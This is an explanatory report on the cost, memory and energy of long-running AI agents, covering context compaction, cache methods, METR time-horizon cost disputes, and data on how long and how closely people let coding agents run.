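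Ordinary summaries made worse briefs because they gave too much space to whatever the record repeated. The best briefs contained the task almost word for word, the current plan, and the facts needed for the remaining work.

The main tests used Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT 5.6 Sol on six benchmarks covering software repair, command-line work, research in Wikipedia and tool use. Each model ran under 22 combinations of benchmark and context limit, with limits between 8,000 and 48,000 tokens. Compared with keeping the full history, accuracy changed by −3.7 to +5.6 percentage points for Opus and by −3.3 to +4.4 for GPT. Each model lost more than two points in at most five of its 22 settings.

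The table gives results for SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems. The costs are for the whole benchmark.

| Context limit | Opus solved | Opus, list price | Opus, estimated | GPT solved | GPT, list price | GPT, estimated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full history | 70.0% | $420 | $420 | 84.4% | $168 | $168 |
| 48,000 | 73.6% | $380 | $130 | 88.8% | $186 | $56 |
| 24,000 | 74.8% | $296 | $70 | 85.0% | $189 | $43 |
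| 16,000 | 68.8% | $313 | $63 | 84.6% | $203 | $41 |

With compaction after every action, Opus scored 70.2% and GPT scored 82.4%, and context typically peaked at 7,000 to 8,000 tokens. On Terminal-Bench, a set of 89 command-line tasks, this method raised Opus's score from 47.2% to 51.8% and lowered GPT's from 87.6% to 84.3%.

The accuracy results are impressive, but the runs were mostly short, which makes them weaker evidence about long runs. With the full history, the median GPT run on SWE-bench Verified ended at 18,000 tokens, and the median Opus run at 32,000. Under the 48,000-token limit, the median task never triggered compaction, so some of GPT's 4.4-point gain may be chance variation between runs. The tighter limits are a better test. At 16,000 tokens, GPT compacted three times per task on average, and as many as 61 times on one task, and still matched its full-history score.

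The estimated costs need more caution because they depend on a price that no host charges. Belcak and colleagues report savings of 2.2 to 8.8 times across the six benchmarks, but they assume that a host offering only short windows would cut its prices in line with its costs, to a fifth of the list price at 16,000 tokens. On τ²-bench, a test of customer-service agents, Opus used slightly more tokens with a 16,000-token limit than without one, and the list-price cost rose from $80 to $83. The estimated cost fell to $16.60 only because of the assumed discount. They also price the original runs on this benchmark as if they needed a 200,000-token window, regardless of how much they used.

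At list prices, compaction made GPT more expensive in 21 of the 22 settings. On SWE-bench Verified, the 16,000-token limit cut GPT's cached reading by more than half but raised its output from 3.1 to 5.3 million tokens, and an output token costs fifty times as much as a cached one. Compaction made Opus cheaper in 15 of the 22 settings, by up to 43%. It could save more on Opus because Opus's full-history runs reread 420 million cached tokens on SWE-bench Verified, compared with 100 million for GPT.

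The five smaller open-weight models that the team tested did worse, each losing between 3.6 and 49.4 percentage points of accuracy on SWE-bench Verified at the 16,000-token limit. Qwen 3 Coder Next lost the most, falling from 53.0% to 3.6%, mostly because its long-winded working left too little room for progress between compactions. Hosts therefore can't assume that a limit suited to one model will suit another.

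### Dropping old results while keeping the text

After compaction, the host must prefill part of the record again. Fu and colleagues avoid this with a method they call cache engineering. The harness leaves the text record unchanged and uses three operations to control which cache entries the model can read.

Append is the ordinary step of adding entries for new text. Drop excludes the entries for chosen messages, such as an old search result, from all later computation. The remaining entries don't change, so the host doesn't have to recompute them. They may retain some of the dropped information, because the model computed them while the dropped text was visible.

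Reposition renumbers the tokens that remain after the harness drops others. Each key encodes its token's position in the text, so if the harness drops the first of three tokens, the other two keep positions 1 and 2, and the next token gets position 3. Over a long run, the positions keep climbing towards the model's limit even though the cache stays small. With a simple rotation of the stored keys, Reposition moves the two remaining tokens to positions 0 and 1, so the next token gets position 2.

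This flexibility makes the server more complicated. Two agents with identical text may need different caches if they dropped something at different moments, so the server has to match the history of operations as well as the text before it reuses a cache.

The team tested a simple policy that keeps all the model's reasoning but only the latest twelve tool results. They compared it on three models and four benchmarks with ordinary summarisation, triggered at 96,000 or 192,000 tokens depending on the model. The average cost fell by 27.7% and the average score rose by 1.7 points. Costs fell by about 12% for MiniMax-M2.7, 35% for GPT-OSS-120B and 27% for MiroThinker-1.7-Mini. The gains for GPT-OSS-120B were largest on software repair. There, the cost of an attempt fell from 20.0 to 9.7 cents and the success rate rose from 40.0% to 43.2%, which cut the cost of each successful repair from 50 cents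 to about 22.

Prices explain part of the difference between models. Fu and colleagues set the price of cached input at half that of fresh input for GPT-OSS-120B and at a fifth for the other two models. The 82.4% of an agent's bill that went to cache reads comes from one of their GPT-OSS-120B tests. With the same tokens, that share would fall to about 48% if cached input cost a tenth as much as fresh input, and to about 19% if it cost a fortieth, as it does on Claude Fable 5.2. The customer's saving would shrink with that share, as it does with compaction, although the host would still save memory.

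Cost and success should be considered together, because removing repositioning from the method lowered both. On a set of 100 research questions, the version without repositioning cost 7.1 cents per question and answered 55% correctly. With repositioning, the cost rose to 10.9 cents and the score to 62%, because runs that would have stopped at the position limit could continue. In another test, the models chose when to drop entries. GPT-OSS-120B cost less than with summarisation, but MiniMax-M2.7 cost slightly more because it took more turns. Both models scored higher.

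### Smaller caches and slower answers

Three other methods shrink the cache itself, with very different effects on speed.

*SideQuest* (Kariyappa and Suh, 2026) has the model choose what to delete from its own context. At regular intervals, a second thread of the same model reads the shared context and lists the search results and web pages that the agent no longer needs. The host deletes those entries when the current turn ends, and discards the second thread's own text. The researchers took 215 successful runs, found where the agent last referred to each result, and trained the model to recognise results that were past that point.

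The accuracy of gpt-oss-20b fell by up to 2% on the set of research questions that had supplied the training runs and by 5% on a second set. On a single H100, peak cache use fell by 53.9%, the highest output rate rose from 828 to 1,523 tokens per second, and the time to finish 424 questions fell from 2,356 to 1,489 seconds.

Still, the compression network of O'Neill and colleagues, saves far more memory but takes longer to produce a single answer. With a context of 64,000 tokens on one Nvidia H200 chip, it shrank the stored cache from 9.0 to 0.18 GiB, but a request that generated 128 tokens took 8.1 seconds instead of 4.4. The model still has to prefill the whole text before the network can compress the cache. Generation after compression was also slightly slower, at 96 tokens per second instead of 104. A host that stores caches for many waiting agents could keep fifty in the space that one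 took before.

*ARKV* (Lei and Ilager, 2026) combines eviction with quantisation. It ranks tokens by the attention they receive, keeps the top group at full precision, stores the next group at 8 bits per number and deletes the rest. It keeps more tokens at full precision in layers that seem more sensitive. On models of 3 to 8 billion parameters, it made the cache four times smaller and kept about 97% of the original accuracy on long texts, but output per second fell by 13.9%.

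| Method | Cache | Speed | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| SideQuest, many requests at once | 54% smaller at its peak | 84% more output per second | Down by up to 5% |
| Still, one request | 98% smaller once compressed | Answer takes 85% longer | Varies with compression and task |
| ARKV, small models | About 75% smaller | 14% less output per second | Down by about 3% |

ARKV's elaborate sorting seems to add little. Plain eviction with the same token limit kept 97.9% of the original accuracy, against 97.2% for ARKV, and was slightly faster. ARKV stored only about 14% of its token budget at 8 bits, so it needs roughly 7% less memory than plain eviction. Nearly all of ARKV's memory saving came from deleting tokens. Lei and Ilager suspect that their own implementation slowed plain eviction down, since other researchers have found that eviction speeds models up.

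### Prompt caching and weak baselines

Prompt caching saves the most money, provided the baseline is an agent without caching. In *Don't Break the Cache*, Lumer, Nizar and colleagues (2026) ran research agents on four commercial models, with 40 sessions for each combination of model and caching strategy. The best strategy for each model cut costs by 41% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 48% for GPT-4o, 79% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 81% for GPT-5.2.

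The researchers disabled caching in the comparison runs by putting a new random identifier at the start of each prompt, which made every stored cache unusable. A developer can do the same by accident, for instance by starting the system prompt with the current time. The study is a good measure of the cost of that mistake, but a weaker guide to how much more a competently built agent could save, because such an agent already uses caching.

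A fixed system prompt of 10,000 tokens accounted for most of the saving. Caching only that prompt worked about as well as caching the whole conversation. For GPT-4o, it cut the wait for the first token by 31%, while caching everything made the wait 9% longer. In longer runs, the history is much larger than the system prompt, so caching the history matters more. Without any caching, the 200-turn run in the arithmetic above would cost about $177 at GPT-6.2 Astra's prices instead of $12.

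The choice of baseline affects other results in a similar way. When Fu and colleagues ran each method at its best number of simultaneous tasks, cache engineering produced 1.18 times as much output per second as summarisation. At 14 simultaneous tasks, where the summarising agent's caches no longer fitted in memory, the ratio was 2.5. The team's headline figure is the lower one, which is the fairer comparison because a sensible host wouldn't run summarisation at a setting where it performs so badly.

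In ARKV's tests, a baseline that stored almost the whole cache at 8 bits kept only 40% of the original accuracy, which makes the new method look excellent by comparison. The baseline's low accuracy probably reflects how it was built more than a general weakness of 8-bit storage, since 8-bit caches are common and Belcak and colleagues used one to serve Kimi K2.6 in their speed tests.

Belcak and colleagues estimate the largest saving, 233-fold, for GPT 5.6 Sol on a test that hides one sentence in a long text. Their baseline pasted the whole text into the context, while their agent looked for the sentence with a search command. At list prices the saving was 70-fold, and most of that came from searching, which requires no new method. Some documents ran to about 500,000 tokens, more than twice what Opus can hold, so the Opus baseline was bound to do badly.

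Failed runs can distort memory figures too. Kariyappa and Suh note that some of the simpler eviction methods they tested appeared to need little memory partly because their runs broke down early, before the cache had grown large.

### Why separate savings do not multiply

An 80% saving from caching and a 28% saving from cache engineering do not necessarily combine to leave 14% of the original bill. Fu and colleagues measured the 28% on agents that already used caching, at particular cache prices. With a different cache discount, the same method would save a different share.

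Each method also affects only part of the work. In one test, cache engineering cut the time spent on full attention by 59.8%, but the whole decoding step became only 16.0% faster. This implies that attention originally took up about 27% of the step, so eliminating attention entirely could not save more than that. If the host then cut the remaining attention time to a quarter, the step would become only about 10% faster again, because most of the time is now spent on other work.

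Many methods remove the same material, so their savings overlap. SideQuest, cache engineering and compaction, for example, all get much of their benefit from removing old tool results. Some methods also interfere with each other, as compaction does with prompt caching. Losses of accuracy can add up, since compacting a history and then compressing its cache can each discard useful information. The only reliable way to know what a combination saves is to run it and measure the cost of finished tasks.

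### Energy per token, per task and in total

These experiments measured time, memory and price, so energy use has to be calculated separately, starting with how much data the chip moves. At each decoding step, the chip reads the model's weights once for all the requests it is handling, but reads each request's cache separately. Weights make up most of the data read when the chip handles one request, but caches make up most of it when the chip handles many, which is when a smaller cache reduces the total most.

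Zhang and colleagues report that the cache of a 32-billion-parameter model takes 16 GB for 64,000 tokens. At 2 bytes per parameter, the weights take 64 GB. The table shows how much data the hardware reads for each generated token in this example.

| Requests at once | Cache per request | Data read per token |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 GB | 80 GB |
| 1 | 8 GB | 72 GB |
| 16 | 16 GB | 20 GB |
| 16 | 8 GB | 12 GB |
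| 32 | 8 GB | 10 GB |

Halving the cache saves 10% for a single request and 40% for sixteen. The setup in the last row uses the same total memory as sixteen requests with full caches, but reads half as much data per token. A smaller cache therefore helps a busy host by reducing the data the chip reads for each request and by making room for more requests to share each read of the weights.

Timings by Zhang and colleagues fit this account. With one request, the time per token hardly changed as the context grew. With 16 simultaneous requests, it stayed flat up to about 8,000 tokens and then rose in proportion to context length. With 64, it rose from the start. Large hosts should therefore get most of the energy savings, as well as most of the time savings.

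If the H100s drew the same power throughout Belcak and colleagues' tests, energy per token would rise by the same factor as cost, 3.6 to 7. The real increase is probably somewhat smaller, because chips tend to draw less power while they wait for data.

Energy per task also depends on how many tokens the task takes. GPT 5.6 Sol's output on SWE-bench Verified rose by 71% under the tightest limit, so energy per output token would have to fall by more than 41% for decoding to use less energy overall. That is plausible for runs that would otherwise reach 200,000 tokens, but much less likely for the typical run on this benchmark, which was short even without the limit.

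SideQuest's timings allow a rough estimate of the energy used in a complete agent task. At an H100's maximum draw of about 700 watts, the chip would use up to 1.1 watt-hours per research question with the full cache and up to 0.7 with SideQuest. The saving is 37% per question, compared with 46% per token at peak output, probably in part because the second thread generates extra tokens. These figures exclude the rest of the server, cooling and idle time, and they are for a small model.

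Developers' own energy figures are for single prompts. Google reported in August 2025 that the median text prompt in its Gemini apps used 0.24 watt-hours, including idle machines and cooling, or 0.10 counting only the active AI chips. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote in June 2025 that an average ChatGPT query used about 0.34 watt-hours, but did not explain how OpenAI calculated this. Multiplying either figure by an agent's number of turns does not give the agent's energy use, because a turn may produce only a line of output while reading a cache hundreds of times longer than an ordinary question. Agent turns and ordinary prompts also differ in how much of the input the host has to process afresh.

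Total energy use depends on how many tasks people run and how many machines the host keeps switched on. A server that finishes early still draws power while idle. Running 58% more tasks would cancel SideQuest's 37% saving per task, and cheaper runs give people a reason to start more.

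## What benchmark records show about the cost of longer tasks

Within a few years, the software tasks that AI agents can complete have grown from those that take a person minutes to those that take days. Researchers disagree about whether developers achieved this partly by spending more for each hour of human work the agent does. The answer affects how much difference cheaper inference makes. If an agent already costs a few percent of a person's wage for the same job, reducing that cost further will change few decisions about whether to use it. If it costs about as much as the person, a smaller cache could make long runs affordable.

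### How METR measures task length

Both sides use data from METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI systems can do. METR pays skilled people to attempt a set of tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and averages the times of those who succeed. It then runs an agent six times on each task and fits a curve to the results:

chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)^β)

Here t is the time a person needs to complete the task, β sets how sharply success falls as tasks get longer, and h is the time horizon, the task length at which the agent succeeds half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the horizon measures difficulty. Agents usually finish such tasks several times faster than people do, and the horizon doesn't measure how long people leave them running.

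In August 2025, GPT-5 had a time horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. Of the tasks roughly that long, it always completed a third, always failed a third and had mixed results on the rest. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives time horizons of about five hours for Claude Opus 4.5 and about twelve hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which followed two and a half months later.

The last figure has a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours because METR had few tasks hard enough to test the model. METR (2026) introduced a set of 228 tasks in January, of which 31 take a person eight hours or longer. METR had measured human times for only five of those 31 and estimated the rest. In May, it warned that any value above 16 hours is unreliable.

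The newest measurements, from November, are in METR's update *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report that GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of such tasks doubles every 3.6 months. At that rate, it grows tenfold in a year. The models did much worse when METR tried tasks that require judgment. When asked to design new AI evaluations, for example, they produced none that METR's staff judged useful, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026). The dispute about cost therefore concerns work that a computer can check.

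### Ord's hourly costs

In *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* (December 2025), the philosopher Toby Ord asked what an agent costs per hour of the human work it replaces. He defined this as the cost of completing a task as long as the agent's horizon, divided by that horizon.

Ord used a METR chart that shows the horizon each agent reaches at each budget per task. METR's total spending was unsuitable because METR wants to know the best an agent can do, so it keeps spending until the results stop improving, sometimes many times more than it needed to. Both axes of the chart are logarithmic, so points with the same hourly cost lie on a straight line with a slope of 1. Lines for lower hourly costs are further to the left.

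Ord found the cheapest such line that touches each agent's curve. The point where they touch is the agent's "sweet spot". Below it, doubling the budget more than doubles the horizon, and above it the returns diminish. Ord also marked a "saturation point", where the curve is a tenth as steep as at the sweet spot, so a 10% larger budget lengthens the horizon by only 1%. Ord concedes that a tenth is a somewhat arbitrary choice.

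The sweet spots ranged from $0.40 an hour, for Grok 4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, to $40 for OpenAI's o3. The human rate on the chart was $120. Agents cost far more per hour near the limit of their ability:

| Agent | Hourly cost at a shorter horizon | Hourly cost near its limit |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | $0.40 | $13 |
| GPT-5 | $13, at 45 minutes | $120, at 2 hours |
| o3 | $40 | $350, at 1.5 hours |

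Multiplying the figures in the GPT-5 row gives a budget of about $10 for a 45-minute horizon and $240 for a two-hour horizon, or roughly 25 times the money for a horizon 2.7 times as long.

Agents with longer horizons also tended to have higher hourly costs, both at their sweet spots and at their saturation points. Ord calls this moderate evidence that hourly costs are rising exponentially and that METR's trend depends partly on unsustainable spending. If so, agents will be able to do long tasks well before anyone can afford to use them for such tasks, and the delay will grow.

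Ord's evidence for a rise in cost over time is indirect, because the analysis compares cost with horizon rather than release date. It also covers few models and calculates no trend lines. Prices for the two most expensive models, o3 and GPT-5, are the least certain, because METR estimated them from the prices of an older model, o1. Ord suspected that their true costs were several times lower. At a fifth of the estimated price, o3 would cost $70 an hour at its full horizon instead of $350, and $8 an hour at its sweet spot.

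### Why a budget overstates the cost

A critic who replied to Ord in 2026 argues that the method overstates hourly costs even when the prices are right, because of how METR calculates the horizon. METR fits the curve to tasks of every length, so success on an eight-hour task raises even a two-hour horizon.

Suppose an agent always costs $4 per hour of human work, so an eight-hour task costs $32. It solves most short tasks and a few eight-hour ones, which gives it a horizon of two hours. With a limit of $10 per task, it would have to abandon the eight-hour tasks, METR would count them as failures, and the horizon would fall. The agent reaches its two-hour horizon only with a limit of $32. Ord's method divides $32 by two hours and gets $16 an hour, although the agent never costs more than $4 per hour of human work.

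The critic found this pattern in METR's data. GPT-5 succeeded on tasks of one to two hours at a median cost of $1.29, but by Ord's method, reaching a horizon in that range takes a budget of more than $10. As the budget rose above $10, most of the growth in GPT-5's horizon came from tasks of four to sixteen hours. Across several models, a simplified version of Ord's method gave hourly costs 9 to 64 times higher than the median for successful runs near the horizon.

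This objection is strong against the dollar figures but less decisive against the trend. By Ord's definition, the hourly cost should be the cost of a task at the horizon, but the chart shows a spending limit instead. An error that was the same for every model would leave the trend intact, but the critic argues that this one varies too much for the trend to be visible.

Unlike the median cost of a successful run, Ord's approach does account for failed runs, which may use up their whole budget. Suppose GPT-5 fails half the time on 90-minute tasks and every failure costs $10. Each success, including one failure, then costs about $11.30, or $7.50 per hour of human work. The $11.30 is nearly nine times the $1.29 for a successful run alone, but $7.50 is still only 6% of the $120 an hour a person would cost. Checking the results would add much more, as the earlier calculation for accepted results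 showed.

### The case that costs have kept pace

The critic's own measure is the cost of a successful run divided by the cost of paying a person to do the same task. For each model, the critic took the median of this ratio across successful runs on tasks between about 0.8 and 1.3 times the model's horizon. For recent leading models, the median was around 3%, or $3.60 an hour at Ord's human rate. The median showed no upward trend as horizons grew from minutes to hours.

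Even at a constant 3%, a task that takes a person ten times as long costs ten times as much, so if horizons grow tenfold in a year, the cost of a task at the horizon does too. Both sides accept that these costs are rising but disagree about whether they are rising faster than the amount of work done.

The critic also asked how quickly horizons would have grown under a spending limit. For each model, one curve gives the chance of solving a task of a given length, and another gives the chance that a successful run stays within the limit. If an agent solves 60% of tasks at some length and 85% of those successes stay within the limit, its chance of an affordable success is 51%. The "affordable" horizon is the longest task length at which this chance is at least 50%.

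The horizon doubled every 3.0 to 3.3 months, both with no cost limit and with limits of a quarter, an eighth and a thirty-second of the human cost. The tightest limit allows $3.75 per hour of human work at Ord's rate. A typical success near the horizon costs about 3% of the human cost, so that limit must rule out nearly half of these successes and make the affordable horizon shorter than the full one. A limit can therefore delay when a task of a given length becomes affordable without slowing the horizon's growth after that. Stricter limits also removed some models from the comparison, leaving fewer points to fit.

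### How well the 3% figure holds up

Counting only successful runs makes agents look cheap, because at any given length they probably solve the easier, less expensive tasks. To address this, the critic looked at shorter tasks, which each model solves 80% of the time, so that the successes are more representative. Costs were still well below human costs, although o1 and its preview version were notably more expensive. The critic also included failed runs. This raised the cost of o1, its preview version and o3, which spend heavily on tasks they can't solve, but made little difference for most other models. Neither check showed an upward trend.

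Both sides' price data are weak. The critic took prices from OpenRouter, a service that resells access to many models, and for two models substituted the price of a later version. OpenRouter listed Claude 3.5 Sonnet at twice Anthropic's own price. Cost estimates can also be too low. Ord (2025) pointed out in April that the organisers of the ARC-AGI reasoning test had raised their estimate for an early version of o3 from $20 to $200 per task.

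The mix of tokens could affect the cost estimate more than the price list does. METR's data gives only one token total per run, so the critic assumed that half the tokens were input and half were output. But long agent runs consist almost entirely of cached input. The earlier 200-turn example, which costs about $12 at GPT-6.2 Astra's prices, contains about 210,000 tokens if each is counted once, or 21.9 million if each is counted every time the model rereads it. The critic's method would price the run at about $5 using the first count and about $526 using the second.

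These two errors would affect the trend in opposite ways. If METR's totals count each token once, the critic's method misses the cost of rereading, which grows fastest. Doubling the run to 400 turns would raise the estimate from $5 to $10, while the real cost would rise from $12 to about $41. A rising hourly cost could then look flat. If the totals include rereading, the method exaggerates the cost of long runs, which makes the lack of an upward trend more convincing. The critic compared the estimates with a few runs whose exact costs METR had recorded and found them reasonably close. That makes an error on the scale of $526 unlikely, but a few runs are not enough to rule out a smaller error that grows with length.

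METR also chooses a harness to suit each model, so some of the difference in cost between models comes from the harness. The critic could not correct for this, but argues that the harness would have to change costs many times over to noticeably affect the trend. It can do so in extreme cases. For example, turning off prompt caching made GPT-5.2 about five times as expensive. Even an effect that large would distort the comparison only if it differed between older and newer models.

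Both analyses divide by the human times, so uncertainty about those times affects both. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that a plausible systematic error in them moved the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction but changed the doubling time by less than 10%. An error of that size would put the critic's 3% anywhere between 1.3% and 7%, still far below the cost of a person.

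Task length is also an uneven measure of difficulty. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed the 228 tasks and found that those between 2 and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. This may partly explain why an agent's hourly cost falls and then rises in Ord's curves, since longer tasks need little extra spending within the 2-to-30-minute range but more once they get harder.

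The critic's case is stronger. It uses more and newer models, and it measures the cost of actual runs, while Ord's highest figures come from multiplying a spending limit by an estimated price. Ord commented on a draft of the reply, and the original article had already listed some of the same weaknesses. The 3% is best read as a rough figure for well-defined tasks, and the flat trend is less certain for very long runs, where the token counts matter most.

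### Costs on open-ended work

Newer data from METR shows agents losing their cost advantage on a different kind of task. In July 2026 METR (2026) proposed an "expenditure horizon", the budget above which a person would achieve more than the agent for the same money. METR introduced the measure partly because the time horizon does not specify how much an agent may spend, a problem when agents keep improving at budgets close to what a person would cost.

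METR tested six models on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. People had already heavily optimised the training program. METR interviewed two leading contributors and estimated that each further 1% gain in speed cost about $2,500 in human labour. Each agent could spend up to $10,000 over five days.

Two older models, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, made no real progress. GPT-5.5 gained about 1% and had an expenditure horizon of $2,300, while Claude Opus 4.8 gained about 1.5% and had a horizon of $3,300. People would have gained about 4% for $10,000. The contest's maintainer would have rejected some of the agents' changes as too brittle.

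These horizons depend heavily on the estimate of human cost. The horizon for Opus 4.8 would be $120 if people could gain 1% for $1,000, and $14,400 if they needed $10,000. The diminishing returns don't depend on that estimate. For the newer models, each doubling of the budget brought a similar gain, so every further percentage point cost more than the last. That resembles Ord's account of agents near their limit. On the pass-or-fail tasks in the critic's data, by contrast, an agent can stop as soon as it has a working answer.

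Cheaper inference would not have helped these agents much. Experiments on rented chips made up 70% to 90% of the cost of most runs, leaving 10% to 30% for the model. Cutting the model's cost to a quarter would have lowered the total by 7.5% to 22.5%. METR thinks its harness wasted money on experiments, but expects that a more efficient one would change the expenditure horizon very little.

### Falling prices and their causes

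Another objection, from Jean-Stanislas Denain of the research organisation Epoch AI, is that Ord compared only models that were among the best available when they came out. The analysis therefore misses how much cheaper the same ability becomes later, for instance when developers train a small model on the output of a large one. gu-log's summary of Denain's article, *AI Inference Costs Drop 5-10x Every Year* (2026), gives the rate of decline in its title.

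At that rate, even Ord's most expensive case would soon become affordable. If o3 really cost $350 an hour, the price of the same ability would fall to the human rate of $120 in six to eight months. Ord accepts that prices fall after a model's release and predicts a delay, so the two views are compatible except on whether the delay will keep growing.

Neither Ord's analysis nor the critic's can show how much long-context efficiency has contributed to falling costs. The cost of a task is the number of tokens multiplied by their price. A task may use fewer tokens because a better model needs fewer steps or a better harness keeps less text. Prices can also fall for reasons that don't appear in a price list, as with Anthropic's fourfold cut for cache reads.

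The critic's calculation would not reflect that cut, because it averages the prices of ordinary input and output and ignores the price of cached input, the one that has fallen fastest for long runs. METR could narrow the gap by publishing separate counts of fresh, cached and output tokens for each run. Isolating the effect of an efficiency method would still require running the same model on the same tasks with and without it. The compaction and cache-engineering experiments made this comparison, but on tasks much shorter than the week-long ones at the top of METR's new range.

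## How long agents are left to run in practice

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports how long Claude Code works before it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted by the user. The median stretch of work lasted around 45 seconds and changed little over several months. But the 99.9th percentile, the length that only one stretch in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026.

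It then fell somewhat. Anthropic suggests that new users changed the mix of people using the product, as the number of users doubled between January and mid-February, and that people returned from holiday hobby projects to narrower work tasks. Both explanations are plausible, but a change in who uses the product could also explain part of the earlier rise.

Anthropic compares these stretches with the time horizon of nearly five hours that METR measured for Claude Opus 4.5, and concludes that people give models less independence than they could handle. The gap is smaller than it looks, because five hours is how long the work would take a human. An agent might finish the same task within a 45-minute stretch, though only one stretch in a thousand is that long.

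These figures cover only interactive sessions, in which a person starts the work and can reply. They exclude agents that other software launches on a schedule, which are more likely to run unattended.

People are using agents more. In a later study of about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic reports that users spend an average of 20 hours a week with the tool. It also reports that the share of projects on GitHub, a code-sharing site, with active coding agents had more than doubled since late 2025. Neither figure shows whether anyone was watching the agents, since a user could watch for all 20 hours.

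### Less approval, more interruption

By default, Claude Code asks for approval before each action. People with fewer than 50 sessions turned on full automatic approval in roughly 20% of sessions, while those with about 750 did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted more often, in around 9% of stretches of work compared with 5% for people with about ten sessions. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving every step to watching for trouble.

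That may be right, but about 91% of the experienced users' stretches ran without an interruption, and the records don't show whether a user was watching closely and satisfied or was away. Experience may not have caused the change either. The study followed people who signed up after 19 September 2025 and was published five months after that date, so anyone who reached 750 sessions averaged at least five a day. These heavy users may have wanted more automation from the start.

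Anthropic also examined nearly a million individual actions by agents that its customers had built on its models. A Claude model judged each action from the surrounding text. About 73% appeared to have a person involved in some way, and 80% appeared to have at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions. Human involvement was lower for complex work (67%) than for the simplest tasks (87%). Some customers may review the results later, in systems that Anthropic can't see, so actual oversight could be higher.

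Only 0.8% of the actions appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. But if irreversible actions were spread evenly, a long run of 300 actions would include two or three.

### Runs that lasted for days

A few projects have gone far beyond these ordinary uses. Carlini describes setting 16 agents to write a compiler, a program that translates code into instructions a machine can run, in *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*. Three other projects translated known mathematical proofs into Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Anthropic's run on Fermat's Last Theorem lasted from 7 to 17 August 2026, according to the timeline in its *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean*.

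The other two dealt with the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists the basic building blocks of finite symmetry and has a proof of about 15,000 pages. *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026), by the company Axiom Math, describes how Axiom formalized the whole classification. A group based mainly at Tsinghua University had earlier used a system called FormaTheoria to check four of the proof's key theorems, as 韩 (2026) reported for a Chinese science newspaper in *AI写下近百万行代码，挑战核验规模庞大的数学证明工程*.

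| Project | Length | Code produced | What people did |
|---|---|---|---|
| C compiler | Nearly 2,000 sessions | 100,000 lines | Set the task, then did not actively intervene |
| FormaTheoria | About six months, with a longest single run of 9.17 days | 994,000 lines | Judged doubtful points that the system passed to them |
| Fermat's Last Theorem | 11 days | 13 million lines | Gave occasional high-level instructions |
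| Finite simple groups | 24 days | 43.1 million lines | Directed dozens of agents |

Projects described as "autonomous" vary widely in how much human help the agents receive. For Fermat, one researcher, Tianyi Peng, provided the mathematical guidance, in remarks as short as an instruction to get a particular theorem done soon. *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean* (Cureton, Ilin and colleagues) lists 31 contributors, and the agents on that project started from a detailed blueprint. The published proof of the classification also needed repairs, and Axiom counted 34 noteworthy places where the formal version had to depart from the printed one.

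These lengths also describe whole projects, and an 11-day project can run without any agent remembering all 11 days. The first attempts at Fermat failed because the agents lost track of the project's state and stopped cooperating effectively. The work succeeded after Peng's team moved it to Prove2Me, a platform that stores a map of which theorems depend on which. An agent could use the map to choose its next theorem without keeping the whole history in context. FormaTheoria keeps a similar map and records failed approaches so that agents don't repeat them.

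FormaTheoria's nine-day run went through hundreds of rounds of compaction, so methods that shorten the context help make very long runs possible. Part of that help is unrelated to price, because the context window limits a run however cheap the tokens are.

Carlini's compiler cost $20,000 in model use, or about $10 per session. At the $120 an hour that Ord used for human work, the same money would buy about 167 hours, or a month of one programmer's time. A month is very little time to write a compiler that can build the Linux kernel.

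Anthropic does not give a price for the Fermat run, but it reports about six billion output tokens from an internal model roughly comparable to Claude Fable 5.1. At Fable 5.1's list price of $50 per million output tokens, the output alone would cost $300,000, or about $10 for each of the 30,300 theorems the agents proved, some of which the final proof did not need. Reading the context would cost extra, though Anthropic presumably paid less than the list price to run its own model.

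### Whether falling prices lengthened the runs

Economists call it a "rebound effect" when something gets cheaper to use and people respond by using more of it. The extra use cancels part of the saving. If use grows by a larger factor than the price falls, total spending rises.

The 200-turn run from the earlier arithmetic cost about $26 on Claude Fable 5 and $10 on Fable 5.1. Suppose a company had been paying $2,600 for 100 such runs a month:

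| Runs per month after the price cut | New bill | Share of the expected saving lost |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | $1,000 | None |
| 200 | $2,000 | 63% |
| 260 | $2,600 | 100% |
| 300 | $3,000 | 125% |

Longer runs can cancel out the savings from cheaper inference, just as more runs can. A run of about 370 turns now costs what a 200-turn run used to, so a company that let all 100 runs go past 370 turns would spend more than before.

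When a customer's bill rises after a price cut, the extra use may come from the lower price or from a better model, which can attract more work even at an unchanged price. To separate the two effects, a researcher would want usage records for one model before and after a price change, or a comparison between customers who pay by the token and customers on a flat subscription. The move from Fable 5 to Fable 5.1 isn't enough by itself, because the model and the price of cached input changed together.

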